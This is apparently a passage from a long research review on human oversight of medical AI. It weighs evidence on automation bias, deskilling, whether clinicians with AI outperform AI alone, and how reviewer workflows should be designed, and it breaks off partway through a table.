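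Experience protected people more fully in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) in 20 cases, with and without AI. When the AI marked something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each group contributed only 30 such readings per condition, so the finding that very experienced readers were unaffected is tentative.

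A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found the same tendency elsewhere. Experts and people with more confidence in their own judgment were less likely to follow incorrect advice. People also agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones.

Showing reviewers how the AI reached its answer doesn't always help them catch its mistakes. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect.

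### Doctors and language models

A language model usually gives its advice in confident prose, which may be harder to doubt than a box drawn on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases.

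Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning. The group with the planted errors averaged 73.3% and the other group 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the drop in those cases was probably about twice as large. Participants could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

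The trial's model is far behind current ones, but that hardly affects the result, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A more serious limit, which Sánchez points out, is that every participant had taken the training. The trial shows that physicians can still be misled after 20 hours of training, but they might have done worse without it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians and a newer model, found that warning cues raised scores by 7.6 points, so screen design makes some difference.

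Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than errors a model makes by itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) examined a model's own errors. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, and the researchers randomly assigned each consultation to have AI suggestions on the screen or not. The AI's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations that used it, and the doctor's diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of those (57%).

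That result is weaker evidence of severe automation bias than it appears. The software also ran in the background of the other consultations, where the doctors couldn't see it. It was wrong in 47 of those, and in 19 of them (40%) the doctors independently made the same mistake. The difference of about 17 points could be due to chance. One of the researchers' listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant, and they chose the cases for difficulty, but the comparison is still valuable. Without it, readers would have blamed the AI for mistakes that many of the doctors would have made anyway.

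*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that doctors and AI find the same cases hard. The researchers built an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and decided whether to change their own answer.

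The assistant was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians' first answers were wrong in 44 of those 92, or 48%, compared with 27% when the assistant was right. The physicians were therefore less likely to know the right answer when they needed to correct the assistant. All 44 wrong answers stayed wrong after the physician saw the assistant's wrong answer.

In the other 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of them. The citations seem to have made a large difference. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one citation supported the wrong answer, but in only two of the 25 where they thought none did.

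This complicates the FDA's approach to decision support, which exempts some software partly because doctors can review the basis for its recommendations. A citation can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. However, Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary the quality of the citations. Physicians rated the citations after seeing the answer, and those already convinced by it may have rated them more generously. The numbers are also small.

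### Where review works better

Doctors don't always rely on AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment with notes by those who had not. A computer program could barely distinguish the two sets, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. The physicians apparently did not copy the chatbot, but they might have ignored it, in which case the trial shows little about whether they would catch its errors.

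Checking a written record can work very well. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who took part in the conversation knows what the note should contain, so a wrong drug name stands out. Omissions, like Purolea's missing validation plan, are harder to find.

The comparison suggests that reviewers do well when they already know the answer or can check it easily, and worse when checking means solving the whole problem again. A quality manager can easily compare a typed batch number with the label, but a physician judging a diagnosis from a written summary would usually have to work through the whole case again to check it.

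### Does using AI weaken the reviewer?

If reviewers need their own knowledge to catch errors, deskilling matters even when the AI works well. The first direct evidence of deskilling came from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the video. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

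Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced such a system. They looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without it, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. According to Sánchez, the drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

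The drop is worrying, because doctors who miss more adenomas leave more patients at risk of cancer. But the doctors and patients weren't randomly assigned, and three months is a short period. A change in the kind of patients examined without AI, or a seasonal change in workload, could explain some of the difference. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention on days when the AI was off.

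A later study in Norway did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
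|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Six of the 13 doctors did worse, five did better and two did about the same. The experienced group's results are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of skill as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller loss is possible. Some inexperienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14. Counting only larger polyps could also hide a loss of skill at finding small ones.

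Pedersen and colleagues explain that the two studies addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Both results could be right if people become less watchful while they routinely use AI and recover once they stop. That would reassure a hospital that plans to withdraw its AI, but would be less reassuring for one that relies on its doctors to catch the AI's errors, because those doctors use it every day.

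Other evidence also points away from a permanent loss. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, although doctors may have been improving anyway over that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six doctors and reported that those who had trained with AI had better quality measures in later colonoscopies, but the sample is too small to settle the question.

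For now, deskilling from AI is a reasonable concern. One study supports it, but a larger one did not confirm it. Neither study tested whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, which is the skill a reviewer most needs.

### Errors that no single case reveals

A careful, skilled reviewer can still miss an error that isn't visible in any single case. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Bhandari described this happening at his own client. Quality staff approved the AI's plausible risk ratings one by one, and only a comparison by site showed that the AI was rating some of a packaging site's deviations too low.

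The pattern was easier to see than any one error. Suppose that 10% of a company's deviations normally deserve a high rating. A single low or medium rating is then nothing unusual, since nine out of ten deviations deserve one. But if a site reports 60 deviations and none is rated high, the probability of that happening by chance is 0.9^60, or less than one in 500. Someone looking at the whole list should become suspicious, while a person approving one rating has no reason to. The pattern is a reason to investigate rather than proof of an error, because a packaging site may have fewer serious deviations than a sterile one.

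Something similar happened on a much larger scale in American hospitals, hundreds of which used a model from Epic, a maker of medical record software, that was supposed to warn of sepsis. When researchers independently checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they had no way to judge the model's overall performance. A nurse might well notice many false alarms, but a patient whose sepsis the model missed looks like any other patient without an alert.

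Patterns in reviewers' behavior are also visible only across many cases. Dreamer advises managers to pay attention if the share of outputs that reviewers correct falls to zero or if reviewers suddenly start working much faster. Either change could mean that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking, and the approved documents would look the same in both cases.

### When review reduces errors

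Reviewers can also make things worse by rejecting output that was right. Three numbers determine whether a review lowers the error rate:

- *e* is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong;
- *d* is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer fixes;
- *f* is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer spoils.

After review, the errors that remain are the ones the reviewer failed to fix, *e*(1 − *d*), plus the ones the reviewer introduced, (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is therefore

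*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review it would be *e*. Subtracting one from the other shows that review lowers the error rate only if

*ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*

If an AI gets 2% of 10,000 prescription renewals wrong, it makes 200 errors and 9,800 correct decisions. A physician who fixes half the errors removes 100. If the same physician wrongly changes 2% of the correct decisions, that adds 196 errors, and the total rises to 296, or 2.96%. If the physician wrongly changes only 0.5%, that adds 49, and the total falls to 149, or 1.49%. At a little above 1%, the added errors equal the ones fixed.

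The published results of two of the experiments make it possible to calculate the same figures for real reviewers:

| Reviewer | AI wrong (*e*) | Errors fixed (*d*) | Correct outputs spoiled (*f*) | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, careless rejections | 2% | 50% | 2% | 2.96% |
| Example, few wrong rejections | 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 1.49% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 30% | 20% | 20% | 38% |
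| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 30% | 46% | 18% | 29% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 17% |

Only the very experienced radiologists did better than the supposed AI, and only slightly, even though it was wrong in nearly a third of cases. These rows are rough guides, because both experiments used artificial tasks and neither was designed to measure the value of a final review. The physicians in the second experiment still did much better with the AI than without it. Working alone, they got 29% of their answers wrong.

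Automation bias can't explain why their final answers were worse than the AI's. A reviewer who accepts everything has a *d* and an *f* of zero, so the error rate doesn't change. Such a review is useless and may give false comfort. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians ended up wrong in 67 cases where the assistant was right. In 61 of these, they had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the right one. They trusted the assistant too little in those cases, although they trusted it too much in others.

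The more accurate the AI is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. For review to reduce errors, the ratio of *d* to *f* must be greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. The ratio must exceed 49 when the error rate is 2%, and 999 when it is 0.1%. The physician who fixes half the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct decisions would cut an error rate of 10% to 6.8%, but would raise one of 0.1% to about 2%. In practice, people would probably reject fewer of the AI's outputs once they learned how reliable it was, which would lower both *d* and *f*.

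Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, uses a related formula based on how often a clinician follows the AI and how accurate the clinician is alone. It describes a reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad and overrides both equally often. Such a reviewer lowers the error rate only if they are more accurate alone than the AI is. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the reviewer must be right more often than that.

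A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still help by overriding it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. For example, a pharmacist who is a worse prescriber than the software on average might still correct its recommendation because she knows the patient was in the hospital last week. Tajima's estimates of how accurate an AI needs to be are less useful here, since he based them partly on experiments in which members of the public predicted the outcomes of speed dates.

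### Counting harm instead of errors

Counting errors treats a wrongly renewed blood thinner and a wrongly refused cholesterol pill as equally bad. Let *H* and *D* again be the harm from an AI error and from the rejection of a correct output. Leaving aside the cost of the review itself, review reduces total harm if

*edH* > (1 − *e*)*fD*

In the example where the error rate rises to 2.96%, the physician fixes 100 errors and creates 196. If the AI's errors are dangerous renewals and the physician's are unnecessary refusals, the review still reduces harm as long as a dangerous renewal is more than about twice as bad as a refusal, which is easy to believe for a blood thinner. If a dangerous renewal is ten times as bad, and a refusal counts as one unit of harm, total harm falls 40%, from 2,000 units to 1,196, even though there are 96 more errors.

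Review can also reduce the number of errors while increasing the harm they do. In the example where the error rate falls to 1.49%, the physician fixes 100 errors and creates 49. Suppose the drug prevents epileptic seizures, and the AI's errors are mostly renewals for people who are slightly overdue for a checkup. If a wrongful refusal is three times as harmful as such a renewal, total harm rises from 200 units to 247.

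Some of the AI's errors also do more harm than others, so it matters which ones the reviewer catches. If ten of the 200 errors are life-threatening and cause 100 units of harm each, and the other 190 cause one unit each, total harm is 1,190 units. Each correct output that a reviewer spoils adds one more unit. A reviewer who fixes 100 minor errors and spoils 49 correct outputs lowers the error rate by a quarter but harm by only 4%. Another reviewer, who fixes eight life-threatening errors and 20 minor ones but spoils 196 correct outputs, nearly doubles the error rate, to 3.68%, but reduces harm by more than half.

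A hospital that measured only how often its reviewers were right would prefer the first reviewer. To identify the second, it would have to record how serious each error was and decide in advance how many unnecessary refusals it would accept to prevent one life-threatening renewal. A drug plant faces the same choice when it rejects vials. It can normally tolerate many false rejections, but fewer during a shortage, when the discarded vials could have treated patients.

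## Do clinicians with AI outperform AI alone?

If a physician must approve an AI's recommendations, it matters whether the physician improves them. Most studies instead measure whether the AI improves the physician's work. But a clinician may do much better with an AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone.

### Three comparisons

Researchers can compare a person using AI with the person alone, the AI alone, or whichever of those two does better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines augmentation as the person with AI beating the person alone, and synergy as the combination beating both. The paper describes an experiment in which people did several tasks with the same interface and an AI that was equally accurate on each task. The first two rows below come from that experiment, and the third comes from the skin-disease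 study by Chanda and colleagues.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Answering questions on skin disease | 71% | 87.5% | 83% |

People did better with the AI's help in all three tasks, but they outperformed the AI alone only in the bird task. In the skin-disease study, 37 physicians improved with the assistant, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Their final answers were still less accurate than the assistant's own, but a hospital whose physicians work without such a tool would probably benefit from one.

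A clinic buying AI software needs to know whether its staff perform better with the software than without it. Where the law requires a human decision, that may be the only comparison the clinic can act on. A regulator deciding whether to drop that requirement needs to know whether clinicians with AI outperform AI alone, which researchers test much less often.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and other fields. To combine tests that use different scales, they expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. In the table, a positive number favors the person with AI.

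| Person with AI compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
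| The better of the two, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was stronger alone. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Approving or refusing a prescription renewal is a task of this kind. Results were better on creation tasks, such as writing a text. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be.

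Whether the person or the AI performed better alone made a bigger difference. Combining them gave better results than either alone when the person was better, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as most medical rules require. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. They did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the fact that a more accurate AI makes it harder for a person to change only the wrong answers.

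Part of the average loss may come from comparing the combination of people and AI with whichever scored higher alone. Each score contains some luck, and the higher score tends to be the luckier one, so this standard is inflated. That can't explain the whole pattern, because the combination still beat the standard when people alone outperformed AI alone.

If the pattern holds in medicine, each time AI improves, a final human decision will start to hurt in some tasks where it used to help, but rules written for the old model will still apply to the new one.

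The same three researchers published an update in October 2026 that covers only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature, selected 420 papers and extracted 1,955 results. The averages barely differ from the older ones. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some extracted numbers may be wrong. The analysis also leaves out preprints, so the newest models are probably underrepresented.

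Only 171 of those 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can't show whether adding a human improved on the AI's performance.

In the update, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which is encouraging for people who want to keep humans involved. In 2024 the researchers had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. The new result is only a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

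### Early trials in diagnosis and radiology

The best-known medical example is now mostly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases using either ordinary references alone or ordinary references plus GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

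The physicians therefore gained almost nothing from access to a tool that outscored them by a wide margin. Goh and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it.

A companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested a different task and got a different result. In it, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about what to do next for five patients, and those with GPT-4 scored about six points higher than those without it. Deciding on the next step often means remembering many small things, such as a follow-up test, and a model's list of suggestions may help more with that than with naming a disease.

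In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their readings, but the predictions did not consistently help. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same image they were looking at. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be best to assign each X-ray to either the AI or a radiologist rather than both.

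The history's usefulness matters as much as that recommendation because it supports the argument that a person can add facts the software did not have.

### Trials with newer models

Models have improved enormously since GPT-4, so physicians may now get more out of them. The most informative trial, reported in an expanded version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), took place in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers created 100 cases from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, changing details to protect patients. Three doctors rated how much good or harm each possible action in each case would do.

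Then 101 American physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They did two with ordinary references and no AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The score rewarded appropriate actions and penalized inappropriate or missing ones, with much more weight on those that could cause severe harm.

Physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it, but still below the leading models working alone. Some made little use of the tool. Those who used it exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case and often left out appropriate steps it had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their actual plans or the AI's. The physicians therefore knew things the AI had missed, but lost points by leaving out steps it had suggested.

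The scoring may exaggerate the AI's lead. A language model graded the plans, and although it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, it often counted a step as missing if the plan only implied it. A busy doctor may not write out advice such as "come back if the fever gets worse", which a chatbot usually includes. However, the physicians were told to write complete plans, and their instructions were nearly the same as the models'.

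A higher score doesn't make the AI safe to use alone either. Wu and colleagues found that following a model's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was better than no advice, but a regulator is unlikely to accept even the best model's rate of about one severe error in 35 cases. Having a second AI check the first reduced the errors further, provided that the model making the final decision was a strong one.

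People using AI occasionally outperform AI alone. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial in which students using a model diagnosed more accurately than both unaided students and the model alone. The paper describes such a result as rare.

Physicians and AI together also tend to do better than either alone on writing tasks. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals judged the medical validity of texts about end-of-life decisions in intensive care. About 85% of the AI drafts revised by a physician earned one of the top ratings, compared with 65% of the texts by physicians alone and 53% of those by AI alone. The study was small, took place at one hospital, and measured what professionals thought of the texts rather than how well families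 understood them. Still, the result is plausible, because the physician has a draft to improve and can usually spot a tactless or mistaken sentence.

Pooled results from medical trials are still largely inconclusive. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies published up to mid-2025. Only two could be combined to estimate diagnostic accuracy, and their result was consistent with anything from a large loss to a thirtyfold gain. In the studies that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together, the combination did not always outperform AI alone.

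### What a written case leaves out

In most of these experiments the AI wasn't really alone, because someone had already talked to the patient, examined them, ordered tests and written down what seemed relevant. When a model outscores physicians on these written cases, the result shows that it reasons well from findings people collected, but doesn't show that it could have collected them.

Written cases also tend to be tidier than real ones. Wu and colleagues used real consultations partly to avoid this problem, but they added information where a case was too sparse to interpret. In practice, a specialist could search the patient's chart instead, though charts have gaps too.

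In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that had to collect the information itself. In Boston, 100 patients chatted with AMIE, a medical AI from Google, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with the clinician. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it.

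Researchers later compared AMIE's suggestions with the final diagnoses of the 98 patients who went to their appointments. The right diagnosis, or something very close to it, was on AMIE's list for 90% of them and at the top for 56%. Doctors who were not told which plans were AMIE's rated AMIE and the clinicians about equally on diagnosis and plan safety, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

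The study compared AMIE, which had only its chat, with clinicians who usually had that chat and could also examine the patient, so it wasn't quite a comparison of AI alone with clinicians alone. The clinicians were supposed to receive AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before the visit, and most of those who answered a survey had been able to look at them. It's impressive that AMIE came close, but the clinicians' advantage on practicality can't be credited to human judgment alone.

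The answer key was also imperfect. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so the answer counted as correct for them was a clinician's opinion.

The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and patients needed a computer and had to have English as their main language. Two people's excluded conditions emerged only during the chat, because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason recorded for their visit. A person at a front desk might also have missed this, but written cases remove this kind of surprise.

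No supervisor had to stop a conversation, though one corrected AMIE after it described a patient's past surgery as upcoming. With only 100 conversations, the true rate of dangerous conversations could still be as high as 3%. Testing how an AI handles a rare emergency would take far more patients, or a trial that deliberately includes people at high risk.

### Better notes, similar outcomes in Kenya

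*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025, most of which reported benefits from combining people and AI. But researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients, who may not recover even after a good decision.

One large trial did follow the patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The assistant read the officers' notes as they typed and warned them of possible mistakes, but they could ignore its warnings.

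Independent experts judged the notes of officers with the assistant to be more complete, and their diagnoses and treatment plans to be appropriate more often. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate was instead about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the assistant, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The results are compatible with a modest benefit but make a large one unlikely.

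One reason may be that most patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, so there were few failures to prevent. Another is that officers often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%, and the experts thought their choice was unjustified 72% of the time. The American physicians also left good suggestions unused.

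The experts judged 42 of the 1,000 outputs at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and the trial had no group in which the AI decided, so it doesn't show that the assistant should have acted alone. Someone also had to see the patient and write the notes that the assistant read. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as death would take more than 100,000 patients, so trials of this size can't show that removing the clinician is safe or that keeping one saves lives.

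### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that AI can improve care for real patients comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which changed how radiologists and AI divide the work of breast screening. In European screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, according to Lund University. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

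ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in early results, radiologists' reading workload fell 44% and the number of cancers detected rose 29%. A radiologist still had to read every scan once, so the arrangement could have cut reading workload by at most about 50%.

Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. A worse screening method would lead to more of them.

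The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 without it (HealthDay, 2026). In a group of about 53,000 women, that is roughly 82 cancers instead of 93. A difference of 11 could easily be chance, so the trial doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers. The trial was designed to show, and did show, that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse.

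Screening with AI also detected a larger share of all the cancers, about 80% compared with 74%, without more false alarms. Epocrates reports that screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. In the laboratory experiments, radiologists followed planted wrong advice. But the software in this program was presumably wrong much less often, and any harm from following wrong advice was too small to cancel out the benefit.

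However, the trial supports a smaller change than people sometimes claim, because a radiologist still read every scan, including those the AI scored as low-risk. If the software gave a cancer a low score, one person still had a chance to find it. No group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone, so the results can't show how many cancers that remaining reader caught. To justify removing the reader from low-risk scans, researchers would have to test that arrangement in a trial and count the interval cancers again.

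Replacing the second reader with AI is already a large gain for the health service. It frees scarce specialists without requiring anyone to trust the AI completely, and the women screened this way did at least as well as those screened by two human readers.

### Which tasks favor which arrangement

The case for combining clinicians with AI is strongest where they do different things. In breast screening, AI determines how much human attention each scan gets, and radiologists still judge the images. For written explanations, AI drafts the text and a physician corrects it. Combining them also makes sense when the clinician has information that the AI lacks, as the radiologists did when they knew the patient's history.

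AI alone does best on questions that include all the information needed to answer them. On written diagnoses, skin-disease questions and specialist advice, models outscored physicians who had access to AI. Someone who only wants the most accurate answer to a written case should probably use the model's. These results are not enough to justify letting models treat patients, because the studies measured answers rather than patients' health, and some of the models' errors were dangerous.

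In ordinary primary care, neither clinicians with AI nor AI alone have yet been shown to make patients healthier. The Kenyan trial found that clinicians with AI made better decisions, but it found no clear improvement in patient outcomes and did not test AI alone. Clinics may still want an assistant like the one in the trial, which improved their notes for about four cents per patient.

None of these trials tested prescription renewals or drug manufacturing, so any conclusion about them has to be drawn from similar tasks. AI alone seems suited to vial inspection wherever the cameras capture everything an inspector would see and the model has outperformed the inspectors in tests. People could then spend their time on work the machine can't do, such as finding out why a batch has so many cracks. Renewals are harder to classify. If the record is complete and the patient's condition is stable,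 a renewal resembles the written cases on which AI already does better. But if the patient has become pregnant or stopped taking the pills without telling anyone, a person or an AI has to find that out first, and high scores on written cases don't show that an AI will.

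## How should human review be designed?

A company that has a person review AI recommendations still has to decide what that person sees, when they see it, and which cases they get. These choices may affect whether the same physician catches an error.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need the skill to recognize an error, enough time to look for one, information that did not come from the AI, the authority to reject its recommendations, and no penalty for doing so. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, similarly calls for knowledgeable and independent reviewers, manageable caseloads, and a log of overrides with the reasons for them in its guidance, according to *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* (2026).

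Human reviewers need regular practice to maintain their skills. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active license. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) suggests similar rules for people who check AI output. Each reviewer would judge a minimum number of cases and take regular tests without the AI. Reviewers who fell below the minimum would work under supervision for a while.

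Reviewers need enough time for each case. If it takes four minutes to review a prescription renewal properly, a physician can review about 100 in a seven-hour day. If a company assigns 300, the physician won't have time to review most of them properly. The physician also needs the patient's chart, because anything the software missed will be missing from its summary. A second AI isn't always an independent check, because, as Gan and Gan point out, it and the reviewer may both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

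Authority means that a refusal stops the renewal rather than just adding a comment to it. Even small penalties for refusing can matter. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a ten-field form, a tired physician will approve more. The same happens if a manager questions every refusal but never an approval.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One way to protect reviewers from bad AI advice is to have them decide before they see it. Breast screening sites in Germany tried a version of this. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women, of whom 260,739 had at least one radiologist using AI software. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious in a scan but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and the radiologist had to accept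 or reject the alert.

The software showed 2,233 such alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. A second radiologist also read each scan and might have found some of these cancers anyway. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.7 in the group without AI. But the radiologists chose when to use the software, and its maker employed some of the researchers, so a randomized trial like Sweden's is stronger evidence.

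Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer requires a full human reading of every case, so it improves accuracy more than it saves work. It can also fail because people cling to their first answer, which helps when the model is poor but reduces the benefit of a good one. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets covering skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake reviews and other tasks. When people's own judgment conflicted with the AI's, they switched only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

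### Two independent readers

Berger and colleagues tested an alternative in which nobody has to weigh advice. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this method was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

The gain comes from cases where the person and the AI disagree. On average, they disagree in about 34 of 100 cases, and the AI is right in 21 of those and wrong in 13.

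| Who settles the disagreement | Correct when the AI is right (of 21) | Correct when the AI is wrong (of 13) | Total correct (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
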